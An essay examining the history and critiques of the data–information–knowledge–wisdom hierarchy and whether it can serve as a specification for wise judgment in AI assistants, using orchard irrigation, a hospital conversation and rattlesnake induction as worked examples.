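# Does the data to wisdom hierarchy help specify wise AI judgment?

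## What is the data to wisdom hierarchy, and what would it mean to specify wise judgment?

The data–information–knowledge–wisdom (DIKW) hierarchy is a model from information science and management. It ranks what a mind or an organisation holds, from data (raw records) at the bottom to wisdom at the top. People usually draw its four levels as a pyramid. Information scientists tend to call the model the information hierarchy, while writers on knowledge management (the study of how organisations keep and use what their members know) prefer the knowledge hierarchy or the knowledge pyramid.

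AI developers are most interested in the top level, wisdom, because a system can get its facts right and still handle a situation badly. They want an account of good judgment as well as correct facts. The hierarchy seems to offer one, since it places wisdom above facts and includes a route from one to the other. To be useful in practice, it would have to yield a specification, meaning a description of the desired behaviour precise enough to tell whether a response meets it.

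### Where the hierarchy came from

Accounts of the hierarchy usually start with verse from *The Rock*, a 1934 pageant play in which T. S. Eliot asked where we can find the wisdom we have lost in knowledge and the knowledge we have lost in information. Eliot did not include data or offer a theory of how the other levels relate. By following citations backwards, Sharma (2008), in *The Origin of the “Data Information Knowledge Wisdom” Hierarchy*, found that Harlan Cleveland, an American diplomat and public administrator, had based a model on Eliot's lines in a 1982 article for *The Futurist* and named it "the T.S. Eliot hierarchy". According to Sharma, Cleveland did not add a data level either, though his article mentioned versions by the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan and the sociologist Daniel Bell that had one.

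The management scholar Milan Zeleny set out all four levels in 1987 and explained them using the example of baking bread. Williams (2014), in *Models, Metaphors and Symbols for Information and Knowledge Systems*, reproduces the scheme: data correspond to the elements, information to the ingredients, knowledge to the choice of recipe and wisdom to the choice of menu. Sharma lists Zeleny's tags for the levels as know-nothing, know-what, know-how and know-why, whereas Williams's table swaps the middle two. Sharma's order is probably correct, because Zeleny gave feedback on Sharma's essay and because "know-how" fits a recipe better than a list of ingredients.

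Most later writers instead cite Russell Ackoff, a systems theorist and management consultant who had taught at the Wharton School. He made the hierarchy the subject of a presidential address to the International Society for General Systems Research in 1988, which the *Journal of Applied Systems Analysis* printed in 1989 as "From Data to Wisdom". Ackoff cited no earlier source. His hierarchy had five levels, with understanding between knowledge and wisdom, but most later versions drop understanding.

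Ackoff did not draw a pyramid, and the earliest pyramid drawing that Williams could verify dates from 2004. Bernstein, in *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis*, explains that readers saw a pyramid in the text because Ackoff wrote that each level includes those below it, and estimated that the average mind is forty percent data, thirty percent information, twenty percent knowledge, ten percent understanding and "virtually no wisdom". The shrinking shares suggest a pyramid, but they are not measurements. Frické (2019), in *The Knowledge Pyramid*, describes them as "seemingly produced out of thin air". Williams blames the drawing for much of the later confusion, because it hides how much Ackoff, Zeleny and Cleveland had written about people and events outside the levels.

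Ackoff's words have been misreported too. *Data, Information, Knowledge, and Wisdom*, a much-copied 2004 web page by Bellinger, Castro and Mills, summarises Ackoff's categories and then elaborates on them in its own words, beginning with "data is raw". *From Data to Wisdom*, from the design exhibition BIO 26, prints that elaboration in quotation marks as Ackoff's own statement, and also credits his 1989 article with a pyramid. The misquotation changes the meaning, because Bellinger and colleagues hold that data have no significance beyond their existence, while Ackoff defines data as symbols that represent properties of objects and events.

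### Ackoff's five levels

In *Opening Commentary* (2006), a pair of conference slides from late in his life, Ackoff defines each level in a single line. These definitions match the 1989 article closely enough to be read alongside the questions that each level answers.

| Level | What it consists of | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Symbols that represent properties of things | None yet |
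| Information | The content of descriptions | Who, what, where, when, how many |
| Knowledge | The content of instructions | How |
| Understanding | The content of explanations | Why |
| Wisdom | The content of evaluations | Is this the right thing to do? |

These definitions are clear enough to work with, though scholars have since disagreed a good deal about them. In the slides, everything from data to understanding serves efficiency, which Ackoff explains as doing things right, while wisdom serves effectiveness, or doing the right things. In *A Lifetime of Systems Thinking*, Ackoff (1999) lists the five "in order of increasing value" and complains that schools and managers give the most time to the least valuable.

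### One decision, from thermometer to shared well

In an invented example, an unmanned weather station beside an orchard records 31, 33 and 35°C on three successive afternoons. Those readings are data, and Frické uses this kind of station as the standard example because it logs temperatures whether or not anybody wants them.

Then the grower asks how hot the afternoons have been. The mean of the three readings, 33°C, is information because it answers that question. The grower inferred the mean from the readings, but information does not have to be inferred. If the grower had asked about the hottest afternoon, the 35°C reading would have answered the question by itself. Ackoff accordingly held that data and information differ in function, not structure, so the same number can be either, depending on whether somebody has a use for it.

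The grower follows a rule to irrigate when the mean temperature goes above 32°C. This rule is what Ackoff called knowledge, or know-how. It turns a description (the mean is 33°C) into an instruction (open the valve). Ackoff thought knowledge was valuable because it gives control over a system. A cheap electronic controller could irrigate the orchard by this rule all summer.

Plant physiology explains the rule. In hot weather, leaves lose water through their pores faster than roots can draw it from dry soil. The tree closes the pores to save water, which also keeps out the carbon dioxide it needs to grow. A grower who understands this can tell when the rule will be wrong. After a night of heavy rain, the mean may still be 33°C, but the soil is wet and the tree doesn't need irrigating. Bernstein interprets what Ackoff calls understanding as this ability to assess errors and correct for them.

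Suppose now that there has been no rain, the rule applies, and the grower understands why. The water comes from a well that also supplies two other farms and a village, and the well is low. Should the grower draw on it?

The first four levels don't settle this. The readings, the mean, the rule and the physiology all concern one orchard, but the decision also affects the neighbours. A survey could add information about their needs, such as how many households use the well and how many litres each one takes, and a sensible grower would want it. But the grower would still have to judge how much a village's washing water counts against a season's fruit, and whether the choice is the grower's to make alone.

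In Ackoff's 1989 address, as Bernstein reports it, wisdom means seeing the long-term consequences of an act and evaluating them against an ideal called omnicompetence, the ability to satisfy any and every desire. That ideal alone doesn't help much with the well, where satisfying one party's desire may frustrate another's. Ackoff's 2006 slides are more helpful because they define development as a growing ability to satisfy one's own needs and legitimate desires and those of others, and count a desire as legitimate only if satisfying it deprives no one of the opportunity to develop. By that standard, whether the grower's wish for water is legitimate depends on how much is left for the village, though the slides don't specify how much that must be.

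### Right facts and poor judgment

The hierarchy tends to conflate two kinds of knowledge that philosophers distinguish. Knowing-that is holding a true proposition that one could state, such as that the mean was 33°C. On the traditional analysis, which Frické sets out, a person knows that something is so if it is true and the person believes it with justification. Knowing-how is having a skill, such as riding a bicycle or running an irrigation system. Ackoff's lower levels mostly concern knowing-that, while his knowledge level concerns knowing-how.

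Neither kind amounts to wisdom. Frické observes that a person could know encyclopedic facts about the countries of the world and be no wiser for it. Skill is not enough either, since a grower could irrigate with perfect technique and empty the village well. In *Transforming the Systems Movement*, Ackoff (2004) borrows the management writer Peter Drucker's contrast between doing things right and doing the right thing, and concludes that "the righter we do the wrong thing, the wronger we become." Ackoff's examples were public institutions. If people leave prison more likely to commit crimes than when they went in, as Ackoff maintained, running the prisons more smoothly makes matters worse.

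The same point applies to AI systems with little adjustment. Suppose a woman writes to an AI assistant from a hospital room. Her father has just learned that he has pancreatic cancer that has spread. She says she is reading the replies aloud to him, and that he wants to know what next week's treatment will involve. The assistant opens with the correct median survival time in months, then describes the treatment accurately.

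Every sentence in that reply is accurate, but the reply is bad because the father did not ask how long he had, and he heard the answer in his daughter's voice. A better reply would describe the treatment and mention that the assistant can also talk about the outlook, if and when he would like that. Both replies draw on the same medical facts and would pass a fact-check, and a more precise survival figure would not improve the first one.

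The first reply lacked contextual judgment, the ability to choose what to do in a particular situation by identifying what matters there, including whose interests are at stake. Here it mattered that two people were listening and that the question was about next week. Contextual judgment is part of the larger problem of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values its developers intend. Developers can give a system goals such as honesty and helpfulness, and the assistant in the hospital room arguably served both, but those goals were too general to determine what it should put first.

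A second quality is revising an estimate in response to evidence, but not in response to distress. Suppose the daughter later writes again, alone this time, and asks directly about the outlook. The assistant gives the survival figure with suitable care. She answers that it must be wrong, then says so again, more angrily. Her distress calls for kindness, but it is not evidence about the disease, and an assistant that now finds reasons to double the figure has failed her. If she instead reported that the pathologist had re-examined the sample and found a slower-growing type of tumour, the assistant should revise its estimate.

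An assistant that behaves properly in both cases has well-grounded conviction. It holds a belief or commitment as firmly as the reasons warrant, keeps it under mere pressure and revises it for good reasons. An assistant can have this quality without contextual judgment, or the reverse. For example, it might stand by a correct figure but blurt it out at the bedside, or be very tactful but back down at the first complaint. A specification of wise judgment would have to cover both qualities, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

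### Four tests for a specification

Ackoff did not set out to specify the behaviour of machines, and in fact doubted that machines could ever generate wisdom. The address took what Bernstein calls a "managerial rather than scholarly perspective", and its audience wanted to run organisations better. So the standard for a usable specification has to come from what developers would do with one. Four tests seem reasonable:

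1. It separates better responses from worse ones when both rest on the same facts.
2. Two assessors who work independently can apply it and mostly reach the same verdict.
3. It applies before anyone knows how things turned out.
4. It gives developers something to train or test a system on, such as graded examples or a scoring guide.

The first test is there because of cases like the hospital room. Developers already have ways to check facts, so a specification that only catches false statements adds nothing. A specification can easily fail this test and do well on the others. For example, any two people will apply the rule "Irrigate above 32°C" the same way, it applies in advance, and a programmer could implement it in a minute. But the rule doesn't distinguish a grower who floods the whole orchard at noon from one who phones the neighbours and then waters only the youngest trees after dark,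 because both comply with it.

"Do the right thing" has the opposite problem. It points to what we care about, and may even be a useful reminder for a person with good judgment, but two assessors who disagree about the village's claim on the water will mark the same decision in opposite ways, each sure of having applied the instruction. The second test requires enough agreement that we can learn something from a verdict about the response, and not merely about who marked it. It doesn't require unanimity, which human examiners don't reach either.

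The third test guards against judging a decision by luck. Suppose the grower drains the well and a storm refills it the next day. No harm follows, but the decision was still reckless given what the grower knew. A developer who rewarded a system for results like this one would teach it to gamble. A more mundane reason for the test is that the assistant has to choose its words before it can see how the father reacts.

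A standard can pass the second test and still fail the fourth, because agreement among assessors is not enough to make it usable for training. If someone defined wisdom as whatever people acquire by living a long time, assessors could apply the definition with perfect consistency by checking dates of birth, but a developer could not use the result to train a system. (It would also be a poor definition. At a conference for his eightieth birthday, Ackoff called it a false assumption that wisdom increases with age.) Training needs examples or scores attached to responses, so that a developer can adjust a system towards the better responses and then check on fresh cases whether the adjustment worked.

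A version of the hierarchy could pass some of these tests and fail others, or pass for medical conversations and fail for disputes over water. Even if it failed as a specification, it could still be a useful reminder to look beyond the facts. But Ackoff's bare definition of wisdom, the top level of his hierarchy, already has trouble with the first test. He defines wisdom as the content of evaluations, and "the village can buy bottled water" is also the content of an evaluation. A developer would need a standard for evaluations to separate that verdict from a better one, and "doing the right things" refers to such a standard without specifying what it is.

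## Do the levels have settled meanings, or is the hierarchy mainly persuasive?

Ackoff left open what makes one evaluation better than another. By the 2000s the hierarchy was standard in textbooks on information systems and knowledge management, where a developer might reasonably look for working definitions. In *The wisdom hierarchy*, Rowley (2007) compared the definitions in a number of widely read textbooks. The books took the hierarchy for granted, but according to Williams's summary, Rowley found that they disagreed on what process turns one level into the next and said very little about wisdom.

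Baškarada and Koronios (2013), in *Data, Information, Knowledge, Wisdom (DIKW)*, set out conflicting definitions from ten of these textbooks. According to three of the books, data have no meaning or value because they lack context and interpretation. Three others define data as elementary, recorded descriptions of things, events, activities and transactions. An entry in the orchard weather station's log, such as "14 July, 35°C", describes an event, so it clearly counts as data under the second definition. Under the first, only the bare numeral 35 would count, because the date and the unit give the number some context and meaning.

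Pigott, Hobbs and Gammack (2005), in *The Noetic Prism*, also found the definitions inconsistent and often contradictory. According to Williams, they trace this to writers defining data, information and knowledge only in relation to one another. A reader who learns that information is processed data, and that data are the raw material of information, still can't tell whether a given record is data or information.

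### One July average on three levels

The largest collection of definitions comes from a study that the information scientist Chaim Zins ran between 2003 and 2005. He used a form of Delphi study, which questions a panel of experts over several rounds. Zins (2007) reports that the panel had 57 scholars from 16 countries, and that 45 of them contributed 130 definitions, which covered data, information and knowledge but not wisdom.

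Zins's web page for the study, *Knowledge Map of Information Science*, lists the definitions. Suppose the orchard's station takes a reading every afternoon in July, and the 31 readings average 29°C. Where that average belongs in the hierarchy depends on whose definitions we apply.

| Panellist | Relevant definition | Level of the July average |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Hawkins | Data are facts and statistics that people can measure, count and store | Data |
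| William Hersh | Data are raw observations, and information aggregates them | Information |
| Richard Smiraglia | Data are unprocessed evidence, and knowledge is processed data | Knowledge |

Some panellists rejected the usual order as well. For Yves François Le Coadic, information is knowledge that somebody has recorded, and a datum is a coded representation of information, so the sequence starts with knowledge and ends with data. Rafael Capurro called the idea that information is put together out of data, and knowledge out of information, a "fairytale". (Williams credits the remark to Zins, but it comes from Capurro's entry.)

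Zins's own entry contains two competing definitions, which place the perception of a car engine at different levels. In the first, the noises a person hears are data, and their meaning, a running car engine, is information. In the second, which Zins says "seems even better", the noises and the perception of an engine are both data, and information is the empirical knowledge that the car is leaving.

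Zins sorted the definitions into five models by whether each term refers to something in a person's mind or something outside it, such as a printed page. In three of the five, including the most common, knowledge exists only in a mind. A developer who adopted one of those three would have to decide whether an AI system has anything like a mind before asking whether it had reached the third level, knowledge.

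Still, the count of 130 definitions exaggerates the disagreement. More than a dozen panellists define information as data that has been organised, processed or given meaning, and they differ mostly in phrasing. The study also collected definitions, not classifications, so the table applies each panellist's wording to an example they never saw. Hawkins, who says that counting and categorising data can turn them into information, might well move the average up a level.

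But people disagree over actual examples. In *CIO* magazine in 1998, P. Glasser gave "Twenty percent of all widgets are sold in Minneapolis" as an example of data. KMWorld's column *The lowerachy of business intelligence* objected that this was information, since a datum used to be the contents of a record in a database. In the columnist's view, Glasser had shifted the whole scale by one level.

### How journalists and specialists use the words

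Baškarada and Koronios also studied how people use the four words when they aren't defining them. They examined the top five Google News results for each word, twenty articles in all. Data and information were used almost interchangeably. One article reported that Australian shares had risen after positive US data, and another offered the latest traffic information. Knowledge always belonged to somebody. Wisdom overlapped with knowledge, but some of its uses implied a value judgment, as in a headline about John F. Kennedy's wisdom on religion and politics.

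Five articles per word is a tiny sample, and one of the five for wisdom used the stock phrase "conventional wisdom". Loose usage in newspapers also doesn't refute a technical definition, just as everyday uses of "work" don't refute the definition in physics.

The other half of the study is harder to dismiss because it involved specialists. Sixteen information systems practitioners and academics, contacted through an international association for information and data quality, discussed the terms online. They reached no significant consensus in 28 responses totaling about 5,000 words. One participant, a data governance architect, said that data by itself is not meaningful and gave the example of ten people standing in line at Starbucks at 2pm on a Tuesday. Baškarada and Koronios reasonably ask whether such an observation has no meaning.

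They proposed better definitions rather than dropping the hierarchy, because most of the literature on information systems relies on its terms. Data are physical signs, information is the meaning that emerges when a mind processes them, and knowledge is a person's beliefs that a community has judged to be true. By these definitions, the July average is data on the station's screen and information once the grower reads it. It becomes knowledge if the grower believes it and the relevant community accepts it. These definitions are at least consistent, but nobody can tell an item's level by looking at the item.

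### The charge of rhetoric

If the meanings are this unsettled, the hierarchy's popularity needs another explanation. The title of Muller and Maasdorp's 2011 paper, *The data, information, and knowledge hierarchy and its ability to convince*, suggests that people accept it because it is persuasive. In the passage that Frické quotes, Muller and Maasdorp approach information science as a field driven by management and organisations, and hold that information theory explains little of what matters there. They prefer to picture an information system as a flow of decisions within an organisation, and they stress that knowledge depends on social life and language. The bare hierarchy leaves out the people who choose what to record and which question to ask, and who must act on the answer. If managers still find it convincing, the reason can't be that it describes their work accurately.

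The pyramid drawing probably accounts for some of the hierarchy's appeal. Williams lists associations with pyramids, including stability, maturity, royalty and age, and found more than 70 versions of this one in an image search in December 2013. He attributes its appeal to people's craving for simple models of complicated things. Some practitioners are critical of it. *The endless cycle of idea and action* (2012), a blog post from the knowledge management company The Cynefin Co, ranks the pyramid among the two most popular and "least useful" models in the field.

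The shape also implies several claims that its users rarely argue for, including that the world contains more data than information, and more information than knowledge. Which level is larger depends on how we count. In the orchard example, 31 readings can be reduced to one average, but they also yield a maximum, a minimum, a range, a count of the days above 32°C and the length of the longest hot spell. The grower could derive more than 31 such statements from them.

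A pyramid also suggests that higher is better and that processing always adds value. But a July average of 29°C could hide one afternoon hot enough to scorch the fruit, so a grower worried about scorching would rather have the raw reading. The pyramid also suggests that the upper levels rest on the lower ones, which Frické disputes on logical grounds.

People often offer a comparison instead of explaining the steps. One of the sixteen specialists called data a raw diamond that becomes information when polished, and another called it a seed. Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, on Zins's panel, passed on a more elaborate comparison from Tom Stonier, in which data are fleece, information is yarn, knowledge is cloth and wisdom is the finished garment. The textbooks Rowley reviewed disagree about what operation turns data into information, but Stonier's comparison makes that step sound as definite as spinning,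 a familiar process that a novice can learn from someone who knows how.

So the charge is fair to the picture but less fair to Ackoff's questions, because "how many", "how" and "why" call for different kinds of answer, however we name or draw them.

Persuasion isn't always a fault, either. *Rhetorical Information Theory*, a work on teaching rhetoric and composition, accepts that the pyramid exists partly to rationalise how machines can process human experience. It recommends that students study the rhetorical effort needed to turn one level into another. In the orchard, that might mean asking who convinced the grower that 32°C was the right threshold, and with what evidence. These are good questions that the standard diagram doesn't prompt.

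### Two replies

In a passage that Frické quotes, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote that a single concept of information could hardly cover all the possible applications of the field, and that a number of the existing meanings would probably prove useful enough to deserve permanent recognition. Bates's encyclopedia entry *Information* (2018) bears out Shannon's prediction. It describes seven categories of definition and calls any claim to a single unified one "disingenuous".

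Shannon's point is a good reason not to treat varied definitions alone as proof of confusion. But Shannon's concept is useful because it is exact within its application. Two engineers who agree on the probabilities of the possible messages will calculate the same amount of information. The textbooks Rowley reviewed served neighbouring courses in information systems and knowledge management, and they still disagreed. Disagreement among people doing the same job causes harm that differences between distant fields don't.

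The other reply gives up the claim that the pyramid describes the world. Jennex (2009), in *Re-Visiting the Knowledge Pyramid*, agrees with the critics that the pyramid is too basic and fails to represent reality, and treats it as a product of knowledge management. Jennex (2011), in *Global Aspects and Cultural Perspectives on Knowledge Management*, argues at length that in the world at large the pyramid should be upside down, because people can combine the same data in many ways and interpret the results differently. In Jennex's account, an organisation needs only what helps with its own decisions, so its managers filter out the rest, which produces the familiar upright shape. Jennex replaces wisdom at the top of this upright pyramid with "intelligence", meaning the specific, actionable knowledge that a particular decision requires. Managers start from the decision and work down to the data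 they need.

Part of the case for the inverted pyramid is Jennex's argument that *x* items of data allow at least *x*! combinations (*x* factorial, the product of all the whole numbers up to *x*), which gives six for three temperature readings. However, *x*! counts the possible orders of the items, and the grower's three readings have the same average in any order. The formula doesn't show that there is more information than data, though Jennex is right that nothing guarantees there is less.

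Jennex also considers it unproductive to pursue precise definitions at the expense of research, and offers working definitions that the field might accept. Although these are meant to end the confusion, they show how hard it is to reach consensus. Jennex counts facts about who, what, when and where as data, while Ackoff treated answers to those same questions as information, which is Glasser's one-level shift again.

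This partly succeeds as a defence of the pyramid. If the pyramid is a tool, we should ask whether it does its job, which for Jennex is to get the right knowledge to the right people in time for a decision. There is little evidence that it does. Jennex developed the revision during one project with an American defence contractor, under a nondisclosure agreement that keeps the company's own pyramid private.

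An AI developer also has a different purpose from Jennex's managers, who already know which decision they face. A grower who asks "When should I irrigate?" could work down from that question without a mistake and never find out that the well is low. The assistant in the hospital room likewise answered the wrong question.

### How much disagreement a specification can bear

Assessors can reach the same verdict without defining the levels the same way. Two of them could disagree about whether the July average is data or information and still agree that the grower should phone the neighbours before opening the valve.

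Disagreement over a label matters only when a decision depends on it. Suppose the developers of the hospital assistant wrote the rule "Give patients information, not data." The median survival time aggregates the records of many patients, so it counts as information under Hersh's definition, and the assistant could mention it. Hawkins's definition classes statistics as data, so under that definition the rule would seem to forbid mentioning it. The developers could fix this quickly by stipulating that averages and medians count as information and adding a few worked examples. The rule would then be easy to apply, but it still wouldn't tell the assistant whether to mention the figure at the bedside.

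The levels can be defined more carefully. *Data, information, evidence, and knowledge*, a commentary on Ackoff's hierarchy, inserts evidence between information and knowledge and names four checkpoints for the step from evidence to knowledge: relevance, robustness, repeatability and reproducibility. Assessors could check the last two by having somebody redo the work. These checkpoints are closer to a specification than anything in Rowley's textbooks, but the commentary plays down wisdom, the level that developers most want help with.

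Disagreement also matters most at the level of wisdom. Baškarada and Koronios reprint three textbook definitions of it. Jessup and Valacich define it as accumulated knowledge that lets a person apply concepts from one domain to new situations, and Jennex's working definition is similar. A grower who adapts the irrigation rule from apples to pears would meet this definition, even if the irrigation emptied the village's well. Awad and Ghaziri say wisdom involves foresight and the ability to see beyond the horizon. A grower who foresees the shortage and drains the well before anyone else can would seem to meet theirs. Only Jashapara mentions ethics, defining wisdom as an ability to act critically or practically on the basis of ethical judgment, but he ties that judgment to the individual's own belief system. A grower who sincerely believes that the village has no claim on the water might therefore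 count as wise.

Baškarada and Koronios try to avoid this dependence on one person's beliefs. They define wisdom as a person's normative judgments that have won social approval as desirable, and they accept that different audiences may hold incompatible views. In this case, the village would approve of one judgment about the well, and an association of fruit growers might approve of another.

A specification can therefore tolerate much disagreement about the names of the lower levels, as long as the people using it agree on a convention. For wisdom, choosing the convention is most of the task of specifying it. Developers could stipulate a definition, but they would first have to decide whether a grower who drains the well has acted acceptably, and they had hoped the hierarchy would help them answer that kind of question.

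## Can each level be derived from the one below it?

Developers could put off choosing a definition of wisdom if the hierarchy gave them a way to produce it. If processing data yields information, processing information yields knowledge, and the steps above work the same way, then a system with enough data and computing power would eventually reach wisdom. Williams notes that many critics of the hierarchy reject this presumption. Ackoff encouraged it, at least for the first step. His 1989 article describes information systems as processing data, often by statistics or arithmetic, and adds that "in either case, information is inferred from data."

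Frické, an information scientist at the University of Arizona, argued against that inference in a 2009 article in the *Journal of Information Science* and restated the argument in 2019.

### What a database can hold

The orchard station recorded 35°C on 14 July. Frické calls a statement like this singular because it concerns one particular thing. We can join it to other singular statements with "and", and we can say that something exists, as in "there is an afternoon on which the station read 35°C, and it was 14 July". Logicians call a language that allows only these two operations existential-conjunctive logic. It cannot express "not", "or", "if" or "all". It is useful despite these limits. Frické quotes the computer scientist John Sowa, who observed that every commercial database works within it. Each row of a table states a concrete fact, and adding another row amounts to saying "and".

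At least some information can't be deduced from data. Frické's example is "all rattlesnakes are dangerous", which would inform a hiker. A language without "all" can't express it. Even in a richer language, it doesn't follow from the records, because a thousand records of dangerous rattlesnakes are consistent with an unrecorded harmless one. The central logical error Frické finds in the hierarchy is the assumption that all information can be deduced from data.

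Some statements with "all" or "every" seem to follow from records, but only if the records are complete. If the station's 31 readings for July are all below 36°C, then every July afternoon was below 36°C, provided the station missed none. That condition is itself a statement about every afternoon, and no single reading contains it. The July average depends on it too. If the station failed on the three hottest days, the mean of the remaining readings is not the mean for July. The problem therefore affects Ackoff's example of easy inference as well as the rattlesnake example.

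Frické's other counterexample is the mass of an electron. Ackoff described data as products of observation, but nobody observes an electron's mass. Physicists calculate it from instrument readings and a theory of how charged particles behave, and it doesn't follow from the readings alone. This example is less damaging because it depends on Ackoff's definition. Frické prefers to define data as anything that people can soundly record in a database, which would include the electron's mass.

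The step from information to knowledge has a different problem, because only some of Ackoff's know-how can be written down. A person can solve quadratic equations or bid at bridge by following if-then rules, and the grower's irrigation rule works the same way. But riding a bicycle can't be learned from rules alone. A coach's tip to corner with the weight on the outside pedal and the inside end of the handlebars may help a cyclist, but somebody who had memorised a whole book of such tips would still fall off at first. Frické avoids this problem by counting only statable propositions as knowledge, including rules such as "if the thermostat is set lower, the room will become cooler". This makes the step easier but leaves little difference between knowledge and information.

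### From twenty snakes to all of them

An obvious reply is that requiring deduction is too strict. Weather forecasters predict tomorrow's rain without deducing it, and Ackoff mentioned statistics in the same passage as inference. A hiker who has met 20 dangerous rattlesnakes and no harmless one has good reason to avoid the next. Probability theory lets us calculate how strong that reason is and how far it extends.

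Suppose that before meeting any snakes, the hiker treats every proportion of dangerous rattlesnakes, from none to all, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the hiker then meets *s* dangerous snakes and no harmless ones, the chance that the next snake is dangerous is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. After 20 dangerous snakes, that is 21/22, or about 95%.

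For the next 1,000 snakes all to be dangerous, the prediction has to succeed 1,000 times in a row. Each success makes the following one a little more likely, so the calculation is

21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 × … × 1,020/1,021 = 21/1,021.

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, and the result is about 2%. As the number of future snakes grows without limit, the chance that all of them are dangerous falls towards zero. To be 95% confident that the next 1,000 are all dangerous, the hiker would need to have met 18,999 dangerous snakes.

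The same 20 encounters therefore give strong support to a claim about the next snake and almost none to the claim about all of them. Yet biologists are confident about rattlesnakes in general because they know, apart from any count of encounters, that rattlesnakes inherit venom glands from common ancestors, so one rattlesnake is a good guide to the rest. We can build a crude version of this knowledge into the prior by giving the hypothesis that all rattlesnakes are dangerous a probability of 1/2. If that hypothesis is true, 20 dangerous snakes in a row are certain, while under the uniform prior they have a 1 in 21 chance. The encounters therefore raise the hypothesis's probability from 1/2 to 21/22.

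| Assumption before meeting any snakes | Next snake is dangerous | Next 1,000 are all dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of dangerous and harmless snakes is equally likely | 50% | Effectively zero |
| Every proportion of dangerous snakes is equally likely | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| Even odds that all are dangerous, with the other half spread evenly over the proportions | 99.8% | 95.5% |

The hiker has met the same twenty snakes in every row. Only the assumption differs, and the snakes did not supply it.

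The top row is an instance of a general result. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider a learner who begins by treating every possible pattern as equally likely. For any case not yet seen, the patterns that fit the observations divide equally among all the possible answers, so this learner predicts no better than chance, however many cases it has observed. In one of their examples, a rule on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most of us would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but a cubic formula also fits the three observations and gives 9. For each of the nineteen possible answers, about 15 quintillion rules fit the observations and give that answer.

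Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner cannot get all its assumptions from earlier problems, for example by noticing that simple rules have worked before. Learning which assumptions work is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies to it. Past problems are consistent with every possible next problem, so the learner needs some preference before it sees any data.

Given these results, the reply to Frické is partly right. An inference from data can be sound without being deductive, and the hiker who avoids the next snake is acting reasonably. But data alone don't justify the inference, so the hierarchy's description of information as something people get by processing data is incomplete.

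### Choosing what to record

People make assumptions when they decide what data to collect, before they calculate anything. Somebody logged afternoon temperatures in the orchard rather than the number of wasps because they already believed heat mattered to the fruit.

Tuomi (1999), in *Data Is More Than Knowledge*, reversed the hierarchy on grounds like these. Tuomi argues that people need knowledge before they can pick out information, and information before anything can count as data. (Jennex's upside-down pyramid concerns how much of each thing there is, while Tuomi's concerns which comes first.)

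Even a bare reading depends on knowledge. A common type of electronic thermometer measures the resistance of a platinum wire, which in a standard sensor is about 113.6 ohms at 35°C. The station displays 35 because an engineer programmed it with the relation between resistance and temperature. Frické makes the same argument with a voltmeter. The datum is that the circuit is at 2 volts, and we need a theory to infer this from the needle pointing to 2. Philosophers of science call such observations theory-laden. If they are right, the electron's mass seems less special than Frické's example suggests, because we can't see a voltage directly either.

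But theory-laden readings can contradict the theories of the people who take them. The grower's beliefs about heat determine what the station measures but not the values it records, so a reading of 41°C could contradict a confident forecast of 33°C. A strict version of Tuomi's order also doesn't easily explain where the first piece of knowledge came from. It is easier to defend Frické's 2019 conclusion that knowledge influences what we treat as data and that data help to build knowledge.

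In a 2010 post for the *Harvard Business Review*, quoted by Frické, the technology writer David Weinberger objected to the hierarchy's picture of how knowledge forms. He takes the hierarchy to mean that knowledge is what remains after people pass information through finer and finer filters. He argues that people instead reach knowledge through curiosity, conversation, mistakes and social roles, among other things, and that it is "the knowing process that first decides which information is relevant".

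The orchard illustrates the objection. A filter can only remove things, and the station's log has no entry about the well, so filtering the log won't lead the grower to the neighbours. Somebody has to wonder where the water comes from. The objection is only partly fair to Ackoff, because he allowed calculation as well as selection, and a calculated result such as an average isn't a filtered reading. But calculating from the log won't reveal the well either.

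Frické warns that if people believe data become information, they will collect data blindly and hope to find a use for them later. He quotes Karl Popper's story of a man who wrote down everything he could observe and left the collection to the Royal Society as evidence. Popper remarked that beetles may usefully be collected, but "observations may not". Searching such a collection without a hypothesis also produces false discoveries. The cautionary works Frické cites include Austin and Goldwasser's 2008 paper "Pisces Did Not Have Increased Heart Failure". If star signs have no effect on health and an analyst tests all twelve at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 46%, assuming the tests are independent.

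### Needing the lower levels

Ackoff's remark that each level includes those below it supports a more modest interpretation, in which each level requires the ones below but need not be derivable from them. A loaf includes flour, but nobody can derive the recipe from the flour. In the hierarchy, a wise decision about the well requires knowledge of irrigation, which requires information about the soil and the trees, which requires readings of some kind.

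Frické's logical argument doesn't apply to this claim, and he more or less accepts it. He writes that wisdom "uses or needs" data, information and know-how, but also needs more. He argues separately that wisdom is a different kind of thing. Tuomi's reversal of the hierarchy adds only that the lower levels also depend on the higher ones.

The dependence reading is true and sometimes useful. An assistant that doesn't know what next week's treatment involves can't describe it well, however tactful it is. But the reading describes only what a wise system must have, and the hospital assistant already had that when it gave its bad reply.

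### Does machine learning revive the climb?

Machine learning seems to do what Frické ruled out, deriving a higher level of the hierarchy from a lower one. A program receives examples and develops a skill without anyone writing down the rules. It even seems to get from recorded information to know-how, since a model trained on written sentences learns to write new ones.

Part of this success can be explained mathematically without appealing to deduction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Suppose the shopper considers only rules that divide a chart of the two features with a straight line. If the shopper has tasted enough mangoes, the line that makes the fewest errors on them will very probably have a similar error rate on new ones. Statistical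 learning theory proves this for any family of rules that is limited enough in the patterns it can fit.

Two conditions of the guarantee matter here. New mangoes must come from the same source as the old ones, and the shopper must have chosen a good family of rules. If no straight line separates good mangoes from bad, the shopper will reliably learn that even the best line is poor. Tasting more mangoes won't help, but considering curves or adding a third feature, such as smell, might.

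Even this guarantee is mostly unavailable for modern neural networks. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks could fit pictures with random labels, yet the same networks did well on new pictures when the labels were real. Networks that can fit anything don't belong to a limited family. A popular explanation for their success is that training favours simple patterns among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model to success on new cases, so the explanation assumes that simple patterns are the right ones.

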